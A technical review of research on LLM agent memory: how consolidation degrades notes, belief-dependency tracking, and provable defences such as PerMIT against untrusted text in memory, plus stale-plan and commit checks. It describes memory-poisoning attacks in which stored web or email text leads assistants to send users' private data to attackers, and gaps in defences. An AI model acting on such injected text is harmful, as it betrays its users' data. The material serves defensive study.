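None of these protocols controls what the model writes. Many agents regularly condense their experience into shorter notes, a step called *consolidation*. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these notes stay useful.

One experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. The model received the correct solutions one by one and updated its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

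Choosing puzzles with a perfect starting score can exaggerate a fall in accuracy, so a repeat experiment with ten runs on 33 puzzles is more informative. Average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first and tenth passes.

Stronger models had the same problem. When four recent models managed their own notes, each improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without a memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped overall.

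Zhang and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| Update method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

The table suggests that rewriting is not the most damaging step, although the researchers call it that. Banning both edits and deletions gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well gained another 20. Bad notes apparently do much of their harm by influencing the next ones. In an online shopping test, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that procedure.

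These notes were lessons about how to solve tasks, so the percentages may not apply to facts about customers, but the risk is similar. If a model shortens "Alice can't take penicillin" to "Alice has had problems with some medicines", no conflict check will detect the loss. Keeping the original records is the simplest protection, but they grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some consolidation.

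### Recovering links that nobody recorded

MemTX can repair only what its recorded links reach. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system that tries to recover the missing links. In the paper's example, an agent believes that the user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a review at 3 pm is feasible, and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the first belief but not the second, so a system that corrects only the contradicted belief may still schedule the review.

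StateGraph handles this in three steps:

1. It shortlists pairs of beliefs that may be connected, using clues such as a shared task or a phrase like "so we can".
2. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second belief would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is *strict* if the second belief would fail, *weak* if the first only contributes to its support, and absent if it makes no difference.
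3. When a belief fails, its strict dependents lose their current status unless they have independent support. Weak dependents without other support become uncertain. Pending actions that relied on the failed belief go back for replanning.

If the user had also offered to join the review from the airport, the meeting could stay. Truth maintenance systems have used the third step since the 1970s, but they were given the dependencies. StateGraph's contribution is to infer them from conversations.

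The consistency property that Wang and colleagues define requires that a belief must not remain current if a strict dependency has failed and no other support exists. A language model classifies dependencies as strict or not, so if it fails to identify the link between the free afternoon and the review, the meeting goes ahead.

StateGraph's developers wrote 50 test cases and reimplemented another system, CUPMem, for comparison. StateGraph identified affected beliefs and actions better than the reimplementation, with an F1 score 6.9 points higher for direct dependents and 26.0 points higher for chains of three or more links. F1 penalizes both missed and falsely flagged items. The larger lead is promising for long chains, but 50 cases are too few to show how often StateGraph would miss a link in ordinary use.

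### Which guarantees survive the model's mistakes?

A guarantee survives if it holds for any content the model might write or any verdict it might give:

| Guarantee | Does it survive a wrong extraction or judgement? |
|---|---|
| The store keeps replaced facts and their history | Yes, for whatever the model stored |
| The same logged case always gets the same verdict | Yes, even if the verdict is wrong |
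| A retraction reaches every derived record | Only through links that the model or the software recorded |
| Two current values for one field count as a conflict | Only if the model put both in the same field |
| No two current beliefs contradict each other in meaning | No, and none of these systems proves this even when the model is right |

A system can get closer to the last guarantee by restricting what its memory may contain. A hospital could store allergies and prescriptions as standard codes and declare a rule that no patient may have a current prescription from a drug class they are allergic to. A database could then reject Alice's amoxicillin prescription without using a language model, as long as every write is checked and the table of drug classes is correct. Such rules would cover only the conflicts that somebody thought to declare, and this one would not help if the model never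 recorded the allergy.

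## Can memory be protected, provably, from untrusted content?

Software can guarantee that untrusted text in an agent's memory affects the agent only through what a confirmation screen displays. Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, has a machine-checked proof of this guarantee for an agent with one user. The proof does not cover whether the person or model at that screen makes good decisions.

Text from a web page or email can stay in an agent's memory and steer an action in a much later session. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated email assistant. When the memory had no defence, the assistant sent users' private information to the attacker in up to 85% of tests with GPT-5-mini and up to 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. The attacker never had direct access to the memory. CaMeLoT's plan checks track untrusted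 inputs only within one program, and MemTX's permission checks control who may read a record, not whether its text may steer an action.

### Noninterference and endorsement

The classic definition of protection is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system satisfies noninterference if its protected behaviour is the same in any two runs with the same trusted data and user instructions, even when the untrusted data differs.

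Suppose a user asks an agent to email a dentist's phone number to the user's sister. The agent's memory holds a web page that lists the number as 555-0100 in one run and 555-0199 in another. Under strict noninterference, the agent must send the same email in both runs, so the email can't contain the number from the page. This keeps an attacker from using the page to change the email, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

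*Endorsement* is a controlled exception in which an authorized person marks one untrusted value as trusted. If the user looks at 555-0100 and approves it for this email, the agent may send it. The two runs can now differ, but only because the user approved different numbers.

### How PerMIT separates the agent from its memory

PerMIT uses two language models. The *protected model* responds to the user, plans and calls tools, but it never receives untrusted text that nobody has approved. The *quarantined reader* can search the untrusted part of the memory but has no tools. CaMeL divides the work similarly, but its planning model writes a whole program in advance, while PerMIT's protected model chooses one step at a time and can change its plan.

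Ordinary software sits between the two models and labels every item by its source. Text the user types is trusted, while text the user pastes and everything a tool returns, including error messages, are untrusted. When the protected model needs an untrusted value, it gets an *opaque handle*, a placeholder such as h₃ that it can pass to a tool without seeing the value.

The protected model has seven memory operations:

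| Operation | What it does | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note that the model composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Fetches an item by its identifier | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Has the reader look for a value in the untrusted memory | A handle |
| crystallize | Has the reader summarize untrusted text (the summary stays untrusted) | A handle |
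| display | Shows something to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Requests approval of an exact value for a named use | "Accept" or "reject" |
| evict | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

These replies reveal as little as possible. A search that finds nothing returns the same handle as one that succeeds, and handle numbers depend only on the model's own earlier requests. Otherwise, untrusted text could influence the protected model by making a search succeed or fail.

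The *confirmation gate* requires the user's approval whenever the protected model passes a handle to any tool. It also requires approval if the model passes a value to a sensitive tool, such as email or payment, and the user has neither typed that value nor approved it for that tool. The confirmation screen shows the exact value, the tool and the source, and it separates facts the software has verified from claims in the untrusted text, such as a sender's name. Approval creates a trusted copy of the value for that tool, and the original stays untrusted.

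### From a web page to an email

This example adapts one by Jiang and colleagues. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up a dentist, Dr. Lee.

1. The protected model calls a web search tool. The software stores the results as untrusted under the handle h₁, and the model gets only an acknowledgement. One page has the dentist's number, and another has text from an attacker.
2. The model requests a summary. The reader writes one, the software stores it as untrusted, and the model gets h₂.

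In a later session, the user types "Email Dr. Lee's number to my sister", along with the sister's address.

3. The model uses fill to look for the number and gets h₃.
4. It calls the email tool with the sister's address and h₃. The address passes because the user typed it, but the handle opens the gate.
5. The screen shows 555-0100 and the user accepts. The software stores a copy approved for email and sends exactly what the screen showed.
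6. The following month, the model can read the number and email it again without asking. If it tries to use the number with a different sensitive tool, the gate opens again.

If the reader had picked the attacker's text at step 3, the screen would have shown it to the user, who could have rejected it. The protected model would then have received only a "no".

### The two theorems

*Action Integrity* applies to every value v that reaches a sensitive tool t:

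v ∈ Typed or (v, t) ∈ Approved

Typed is the set of exact values the user has typed. Approved is the set of value and tool pairs the user has approved, either earlier or during this call. In words, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved for that tool. This holds whatever the attacker writes and however the protected model behaves. The proof shows that the property holds at the start and that no step of the software can break it. It assumes that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored items and displays values faithfully, and that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool.

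*Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same trusted memory, typed input, random choices and number of steps. Their untrusted content can differ in any way:

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

D is the full record of what the screens displayed and what the user decided. B is the sequence of the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Under the theorem, if the screens and decisions are the same, the agent behaves the same. An attacker can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing what the screens display or what the user decides. In the dentist example, an attacker could rewrite every page in the memory without changing the agent's actions, as long as the screens and the user's decisions stayed the same. If one screen showed 555-0100 and the other 555-0199, the theorem would allow different emails.

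The displayed text can still be harmful even when the theorem holds. When the reader finds several candidates, it writes previews to help the user choose, and hostile text can influence those previews.

Approvals also aren't tied to a purpose, a time or the other values in a call. Suppose the user once typed "2000" as the rent, and later approved a plumber's account number for a payment of $80. The agent could then pay the plumber $2,000 without opening the gate, and Action Integrity would still hold. Approving a value for email also makes it readable to the protected model, which can then include it in a web search without asking. An optional setting closes this gap, but not the one that allows the overpayment.

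### What Lean checked

| Kind of support | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked in Lean | Both theorems for the single-user core, with runs of any length and any behaviour by the protected model |
| Proved on paper | Full runs in which one operation processes a whole collection of items; approvals that persist after the rest of a call fails; comparisons that start partway through a run; all results about memory shared between users |
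| Argued informally | The match between the Lean model and the paper's own semantics, which differ in ten listed ways |

The table leaves out the software that people would run, because nobody has proved that it matches either model. Without such a proof, code can be insecure even if the policy it is meant to follow is provably secure. Das and colleagues tested a defence based on such a policy in the Trojan Hippo benchmark, and it stopped every attack. But when Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark's code with the language model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded against this defence with each of two kinds of memory. The code did not fully implement the policy, because one component recorded that the agent had read untrusted text but the code never passed this on to the component guarding outgoing email.

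PerMIT could have a similar bug. Jiang and colleagues currently supply the Lean files only on request, which makes the proof harder for outsiders to check.

### Results on Trojan Hippo

To test PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues placed the benchmark's hostile text in the untrusted memory and ran the agent in a later session. They also tried to pass a value directly from the reader to the email tool, in case the agent never did so on its own. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address reached the email tool.

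Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then a usefulness score out of 100. The score is the harmonic mean of the results on seven kinds of harmless task, so completely failing any one kind makes the whole score zero.

| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory search, no defence | 0%, 82 | 10%, 67 | 80%, 54 | 20%, 99 |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0%, 96 | 10%, 91 | 10%, 90 | 0%, 86 |
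| PerMIT, gate always decides correctly | 0%, 96 | 0%, 91 | 0%, 90 | 0%, 86 |
| PerMIT, agent's own model decides | 0%, 90 | 0%, 87 | 0%, 89 | 0%, 79 |
| PerMIT, small model (Qwen-3.5-4B) decides | 0%, 77 | 0%, 78 | 0%, 50 | 0%, 80 |

The second row, where the gate accepted everything, matters most for judging the verifiers. At most 10% of those attacks succeeded, often because the reader ignored or refused the hostile text. With 20 attacks per configuration, only about four across all four models would have succeeded without a working gate, which is far too few to establish that a language model is a reliable gatekeeper. PerMIT also searches the memory differently from the undefended system, so its higher usefulness scores with three of the models don't measure the effect of the gate.

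### Who decides at the gate?

A value that PerMIT treats as trusted can still be false. If a hostile page gives 555-0199 as the dentist's number, the user will probably approve it, and the sister will get the wrong number even though both theorems still hold.

PerMIT reduces every attack it considers to a decision at the gate, so safety depends on whoever makes that decision. In tests on harmless tasks with three of the models, the gate opened about once per task. People who approve something that often may stop reading carefully. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much effort confirming takes or how well people do it.

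Letting a language model make the decisions saves that effort but undermines Action Integrity, which assumes that acceptance reflects the user's intent. This guarantees only that the user typed each value or a language model accepted it. The verifying model must read the hostile text to judge it, so the original problem returns in a smaller form, and nobody can prove that the model will judge correctly.

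Using a model as the gate is still much better than having no gate. The model sees the user's request and answers one narrow question about an exact value, and the software logs the answer. But Jiang and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who tailor their text to the verifier, which they list as an open question. Across the four models in the table, the agent's own model, acting as verifier, also wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless values, and the small verifier rejected 8% to 32%. It seems sensible to let a model decide routine cases and to ask a person about actions that can't be undone.

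### Sharing approvals between agents

PerMIT also lets users benefit from one another's approvals. In the tests, an item that collected ten approvals became available to everyone without further confirmation. If a user rejects an item, its promotion pauses while up to 31 later users vote, and resumes only if 20 of them accept it.

Suppose an attacker controls two accounts, and each honest reviewer has at least a 60% chance of catching a harmful item, whatever the earlier reviewers decided. To reach ten approvals without a rejection, the attacker needs eight honest reviewers to miss it:

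0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%

Adding the chance that a vote wrongly clears the item raises the limit to about 0.9% per attempt.

The 60% assumption is doubtful if the reviewers are copies of one model, because a text that fools one copy will probably fool the others. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated mistakes raised the risk. In their live test on τ²-bench, communities of 12 to 90 agents worked on telecom support tasks, wrote down what they learned and reviewed one another's notes. Each community used a single family of models for every role, yet none of the 12 hostile entries the researchers submitted became available to everyone. That is encouraging, but no successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%.

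The shared notes did help new agents on 24 telecom tasks that the community had not seen, with two attempts at each. These are the average completion scores with notes from 90 agents:

| Model | No notes | Notes that passed review | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The unreviewed notes scored slightly higher, so the benefit comes from sharing experience, and the review is there for safety. In banking tasks, shared notes brought no detectable gain, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed.

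### Limiting actions instead of hiding text

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lets the model read untrusted notes but limits what they can authorize. Each item's authority depends on the channel it came through, and a summary is only as trusted as its least trusted source. An untrusted value can determine a payment only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action. The approval covers the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once, so it would prevent the $2,000 payment to the plumber. Hostile text can still bias the model's answers, however, whereas PerMIT keeps such text from the model until somebody approves it.

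The proof is more limited than PerMIT's. A model checker searched all 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation. It also confirmed that no single step can break the safety property, even from states the system never reaches. Louck argues by hand that the result extends to any number of items and sessions.

In tests with eight language models, direct attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 84% of the time, and none succeeded with the defence. These tests assume correct labels and honest trusted sources. When Louck simulated an attacker who had compromised two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

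### Limiting how far untrusted text can change a belief

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) proposes a memory that assigns a probability to each possible value of a fact. Each new observation has a reliability

r = min(provenance, content)

Provenance is the trust placed in the channel, and content is a score for how confident the wording sounds. Tentative wording can lower r, but confident wording cannot raise it above the channel's trust level. This limit matters because confidently worded falsehoods averaged 0.96 on the content score.

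With two possible values, each observation multiplies the odds of the observed value by r/(1 − r). If r is at most 0.5, this factor is at most 1, so repeating a falsehood never makes it more believable. In Singh's simulation, 50 false observations from a channel with a trust level of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones. The defence failed at trust levels above about 0.55. The safe level also depends on the number of possible values. With three, repetition can strengthen a falsehood under the same formula once r exceeds one third.

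The limit also holds back correct updates. When these came through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The method requires the software to keep treating untrusted text as untrusted after a trusted tool has passed it on, and Singh has not built that part.

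## How can an agent tell that a stored plan is out of date?

An agent can tell by comparing the information the plan was based on with the current information just before it acts. Keeping its memory up to date is not enough, because the latest plan may be based on an old requirement. In the shipping example by Chen and colleagues, a planning agent made plan p₃ from requirement r₃, and the customer's cancellation then replaced r₃ with r₄. A second agent had the latest plan, p₃, and the latest requirement, r₄, but still shipped the order.

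A static check of the plan would not help, because shipping an order breaks no rule. Khan's protection against stale generation would not help either, because it covers what an agent reads and writes within one operation, and the planner finished its operation before the customer cancelled.

### Two meanings of "current"

Let D(a) be the set of items that an action a depends on, such as the customer's requirement. Each item has one owner, and only the owner can change it. For each item x in D(a), Chen and colleagues distinguish three versions:

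- F(x) is the version behind the plan.
- C(x) is the version in the acting agent's own memory.
- H(x) is the version that the owner holds now.

The action is *observation-current* if C(x) = H(x) for every x in D(a), and *derivation-current* if F(x) = H(x) for every x in D(a). Neither implies the other:

| Situation | F | C | H | Observation-current? | Derivation-current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
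| Old plan, refreshed memory | r₃ | r₄ | r₄ | Yes | No |
| New plan, memory not yet refreshed | r₄ | r₃ | r₄ | No | Yes |

The first row is the shipping example. In the second row, a planner has made a new plan from r₄ and given it to an agent whose copy of the requirement is still r₃.

### How PlanFence checks a plan

PlanFence, the system by Chen and colleagues, works like this:

1. When the application stores a plan, it attaches *parent links*, which are the exact identifiers of the records it gave the planner. Nobody can edit a stored record, so any change creates a new record with a new identifier.
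2. Before a protected action, the application notes which version of each item in D(a) the agent has in its own memory. This gives C.
3. PlanFence follows the parent links back from the plan and stops on each branch at the first item in D(a). The versions it finds there are the *dependency frontier*, F.
4. It asks the owners of those items for their current versions, H.
5. If F, C and H agree for every item, the action goes ahead. Otherwise PlanFence fetches any records the agent lacks and requests a new plan.
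6. It checks the new plan in the same way, and a second mismatch blocks the action.

If the shipping plan depends on a colleague's review of r₃, the links lead from the plan to the review and then to r₃, where the search stops. If one branch leads to r₃ and another to r₄, the plan mixes two versions and PlanFence blocks the action. It also blocks the action if a record is missing or an owner doesn't reply.

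In the original example, F is r₃ and H is r₄, so the agent has to make a new plan from the cancellation. PlanFence also requests a new plan in the table's second row, where the existing plan is fine, which is safe but wastes some work.

When a belief is withdrawn, MemTX repairs everything derived from it, which requires a service that tracks every derivation. PlanFence works backwards from the plan to the beliefs it depends on, so the agents can keep separate stores.

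### What the guarantee assumes

The soundness proposition has two parts. First, refreshing the agent's memory never changes F, because stored records and their links never change, so a refresh cannot make an old plan look new. Second, if F(x) = H(x) for every x in D(a), then every input the assumptions cover matches the version its owner returned during the check. This follows because the search must reach each covered input, and PlanFence blocks if it finds two versions of one item, so the version it compares is the one behind the plan.

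The assumptions are:

- Records never change, and their identifiers match their contents.
- Parent links correctly name the inputs that the application recorded for the plan.
- D(a) includes every shared input that matters to the action, and the search can reach each one without first meeting another item in D(a).
- The store still holds the older records that the search needs.
- Owners are honest, and nobody can forge their replies.

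The third assumption is the most demanding. If the planner also used the delivery address and the application left it out of D(a), PlanFence will not detect a change of address. An application can reduce this risk by logging and declaring every record it gives the model, without guessing which ones influenced the plan. Declaring too many records only causes unnecessary replanning or blocking.

The search can also stop too early. Suppose a plan relies on a price quote, which relies on an exchange rate. If the application declares only the quote, PlanFence checks that the quote is still the latest one but does not check the exchange rate.

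A plan can be up to date and still be bad. In a control test where nothing had changed, 2 of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong.

### Does the check catch stale plans?

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows with no checks. In 15 of them, the acting agent had the new requirement but followed the old plan and took the wrong action. In another 10, it had both the new requirement and an old plan but acted correctly. Only 3 agents had an outdated copy of the requirement. The researchers had intended to count outdated copies and defined the measure of stale plans after seeing the results, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't establish how common it is.

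A second experiment used S-Bus, Khan's system for rejecting writes based on outdated reads. S-Bus detected all 30 changes when one agent both planned and acted, but none when a second agent inherited the plan. The second agent had read only the new requirement, so S-Bus had no record of what the planner had read. Once S-Bus received the versions the plan was based on, it again detected all 30. PlanFence detected 29 of the 30, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

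In the third experiment, teams of five live agents, all running the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, carried out 30 tasks such as making reservations. The requirement changed once, after planning. A system that only refreshed the agent's memory acted on the old plan all 30 times. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly, as did a system with one central store that also tracked the plan's inputs.

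This comparison puts the memory-only system at a disadvantage, because that system refreshed the agent's memory only after the agent had chosen its action. In a separate run, the agent received the new requirement before choosing, and it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. All 30 tasks still failed, because a later auditing agent had the old requirement and took a wrong corrective action. PlanFence passes the current requirement to the auditor. Chen and colleagues did not test refreshing every agent's memory before it acts, which might have worked nearly as well as PlanFence.

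### Checking before acting or announcing every change

The obvious alternative is for owners to announce every change to every agent. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods by replaying recorded decisions over an emulated mobile network. The table gives the median delay per action:

| Changes per action | Announce every change | PlanFence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms |
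| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms |

With N agents and ρ changes per action, owners send ρ(N − 1) announcements per action, or 64 for five agents and 16 changes. PlanFence needs one query for each item in D(a), and a second if the agent replans, no matter how often the items change. Announcing is faster when there is about one change per action or fewer, because PlanFence contacts the owner even if nothing has changed. For comparison, one call to the language model took about 600 ms.

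Announcing changes less often is faster but unsafe. With four changes per action, synchronizing only at every second workflow step let through 42 invalid actions out of 330.

PlanFence also reduces traffic by querying only the items in D(a). Its traffic stayed at 8.1 KiB per action as the shared memory grew from 8 to 128 items, while the traffic of a method that queried every item rose from 16.4 to 81.7 KiB. This advantage disappears if an action depends on every item in memory.

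### The gap between the last check and the action

PlanFence's guarantee ends when the owners reply, and an item can change between the reply and the action. In tests with changes arriving throughout, this happened to 1 of the 252 actions PlanFence released. The item changed about 9 ms after the owner's reply arrived.

A plan can also go out of date while the model is writing it. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and replanning takes δ seconds, the probability that nothing changes in the meantime is

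e^(−λδ)

If an item changes twice per second on average and replanning takes two seconds, the chance that the item stays unchanged during replanning is about 2%. PlanFence blocked all 30 actions in that test. With one change every four seconds, the chance is 61%, and PlanFence allowed 16 of 30 actions. It allowed all 30 when only unrelated items changed. Blocking is the safe response, but an agent that needs a minute to replan will often be unable to act on an item that changes every minute.

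Security researchers call this kind of gap between a check and an action a "time-of-check to time-of-use" vulnerability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes having a language model identify pairs of tools with this vulnerability, then merging each pair into one tool so that the agent no longer spends time generating text between the check and the action.

A database can close the gap between checking and writing by doing both in a single step. Zheng and colleagues, who compared version checks with condition checks, also forced changes into the gap left by a separate check. The separate check then let through unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. Checks built into the write let none through, at least for the conditions the researchers had declared. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check failed in at most 0.2% of attempts, so ordinary testing could easily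 miss the fault.

### Holding effects back until commit

An email server can't check a plan and send a message in a single step, so other software has to hold the message back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

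Atomix therefore treats effects differently depending on whether they can be undone. It makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if the trip falls through. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. When the agent has finished, the software coordinating the agents *seals* the transaction, after which nobody can add reads or effects to it.

Each transaction has a number e from a running counter, and each resource r has a marker m(r). The coordinating software raises m(r) to e once every transaction on r with a lower number has finished. A sealed transaction can commit only when

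m(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed

Suppose transaction 7 reads a hotel reservation and transaction 5 then changes it. Transaction 7 has to wait for transaction 5 to finish. Atomix then aborts transaction 7 because the reservation it read is out of date. This prevents the email based on the old reservation from being sent, and the agent tries again.

This protection works only if every tool call goes through Atomix, each tool is described correctly, and the coordinating software never raises a marker too early. Atomix sent no emails in 500 trials where the email should have been held back, and it sent all 500 that should have gone out. A method that tries to repair the damage afterwards sent 80% of the emails that should have been held back. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 60% of them.

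In another test, failures were deliberately injected into 30% of tool calls. Agents using Atomix completed 57% of retail tasks cleanly, about the same as the 53% for agents that restored a saved checkpoint. Agents using the other methods completed at most 7%. Atomix can't release two irreversible effects as a unit, so a payment may go through and the email after it may fail.

Atomix alone would not detect the cancelled order, because the second agent read the latest versions, p₃ and r₄. But Atomix can run an extra check before committing, and a check like PlanFence's could run at that point.

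Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back the effects of a whole task. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The commit rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Task T can commit only if it is valid under Cₜ (the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at time t). Its external effects E must also still be in the outbox, and its local writes W and deletions D must be reversible.

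Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. Suppose an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message from the summary. Each step looks routine, but the record shows that the message may contain the key. In the researchers' tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they did harm, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around risks that Cordon checks for, so its detection rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

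Cordon uses the permissions and policy in force at commit time, so it can catch a permission that someone withdrew during the task. None of its nine commit rules requires the data that the agent read to be current.

### Evidence, policy and authority

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, want all of an agent's inputs to be current at the same time. In their example, a purchasing agent reads stock levels (data), a supplier's certificate (evidence), a spending limit (policy) and a manager's approval (authority). Any of these can change while the model prepares the order, and a serializable database protects only the stock levels.

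The certificate file can stay the same after the issuer revokes the certificate, so He and Yu record both the file's contents and the issuer's statement that this certificate is the valid one.

Their property, *strict cognitive serializability*, requires the database changes to be serializable. It also requires a moment s, no later than the moment d when the order is permanently stored, such that

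value(i, t) = shown(i) for every input i and every time t from s to d

In He and Yu's system, shown(i) is what the model saw. Trusted software records every input on its way to the model. When the order is ready, the software locks the local data and asks outside issuers to reserve theirs, which means promising not to change it until the order is stored. It then compares the current values with the recorded ones. PlanFence also asks owners for their current values, but He and Yu's system prevents those values from changing between the check and the storing of the order.

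The protocol holds no locks while the model is reasoning, so it adds little overhead. In tests with simulated agents that took 1.4 seconds on average to reason, it added 3.22 ms per commit.

He and Yu prove on paper that, under seven assumptions, every order their strict system commits has this property. Each transaction takes all its locks before releasing any, so conflicting transactions have a definite order, and the comparison shows that the inputs still match. The assumptions cover the capture of inputs, the registry of rules and operations, the order of locking, the cooperation of other programs, the database's reads, the outside issuers, and permanent storage.

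Two of these requirements will be hard to satisfy in practice. The software must capture every input that matters, as PlanFence must, and He and Yu warn that the system might fail to block an order if it missed one. Outside issuers must also cooperate. If a connection drops and nobody knows whether the order went through, the issuer has to keep its reservation until it receives proof either way. An issuer that has just discovered a fraudulent certificate may reasonably refuse to wait.

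Some checks are provably impossible. Suppose an order is valid in one situation and invalid in another, and the system receives the same information in both. A system that sometimes approves the order in the first situation will sometimes approve it in the second. For example, if an issuer never publishes its revocations, no checker can both accept valid certificates and reliably reject revoked ones.

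He and Yu offer a weaker standard, which tests all the current values together, for cases where the inputs have changed but the order may still be acceptable. Suppose an agent plans to order 50 units when existing commitments are 20 and the cap is 100. The order still fits if only the commitments rise to 45, making the total 95, or if only the cap falls to 80, since the total is still 70. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 80, so checking each change separately would wrongly approve the order.

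The paper's test of this case relies on a false inequality. The test uses an order of 60, commitments of 45 and a cap of 80, and counts approval as correct because 60 + 45 ≤ 80. The sum is 105, and an earlier section of the paper correctly calls the same inequality false. Either the prototype approved an invalid order or the paper misreports the test, so the test as reported doesn't support the claim that the prototype handled all 28 test scenarios correctly. The error doesn't affect the theorem about the strict standard.

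When an input changed in 20% of transactions, the strict version committed 80.1% of orders and the weaker version committed 92.8%. The weaker version committed more because it still accepted some orders after an input changed.

### When a change makes no difference

PlanFence would request a new plan even if someone had only corrected a typo in the requirement. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in their version check, but not in their condition check. They also tested a cruder check, which blocks a write if anything in the system has changed. It blocked every write after a harmless change and safely completed only 29.0% of all trials, fewer than either of the other two checks.

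How often a version check needlessly blocks an attempt depends on how busy the system is and what share of changes are harmless. In a test with 16 programs making changes at random times, the check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes treating a changed version as a reason to recheck the plan rather than discard it. Suppose an agent is about to refund 80. If its refund limit changes to 90, the plan is still valid, but if the limit changes to 50, the system blocks the refund. A change to the customer's display name only requires updating the text. In other cases the agent has to replan.

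The version check, like the condition check, depends on a complete list of the conditions that matter. It caught three of the five hazards that the condition check missed, such as an expired approval, because they changed the record. It missed the other two because they appeared only in other tables. The condition check is therefore better for something like a refund limit, where the conditions are short and clear. The version check is safer for a plan whose reasons exist only in a language model's prose, although it causes more replanning.

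What the system tells the agent after a block also matters. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in 1,839 cases where no retry was safe:

| What the model received | Tried the action again |
|---|---|
| A notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A notice that a condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
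| The failed condition itself, with its current value | 1.6% |
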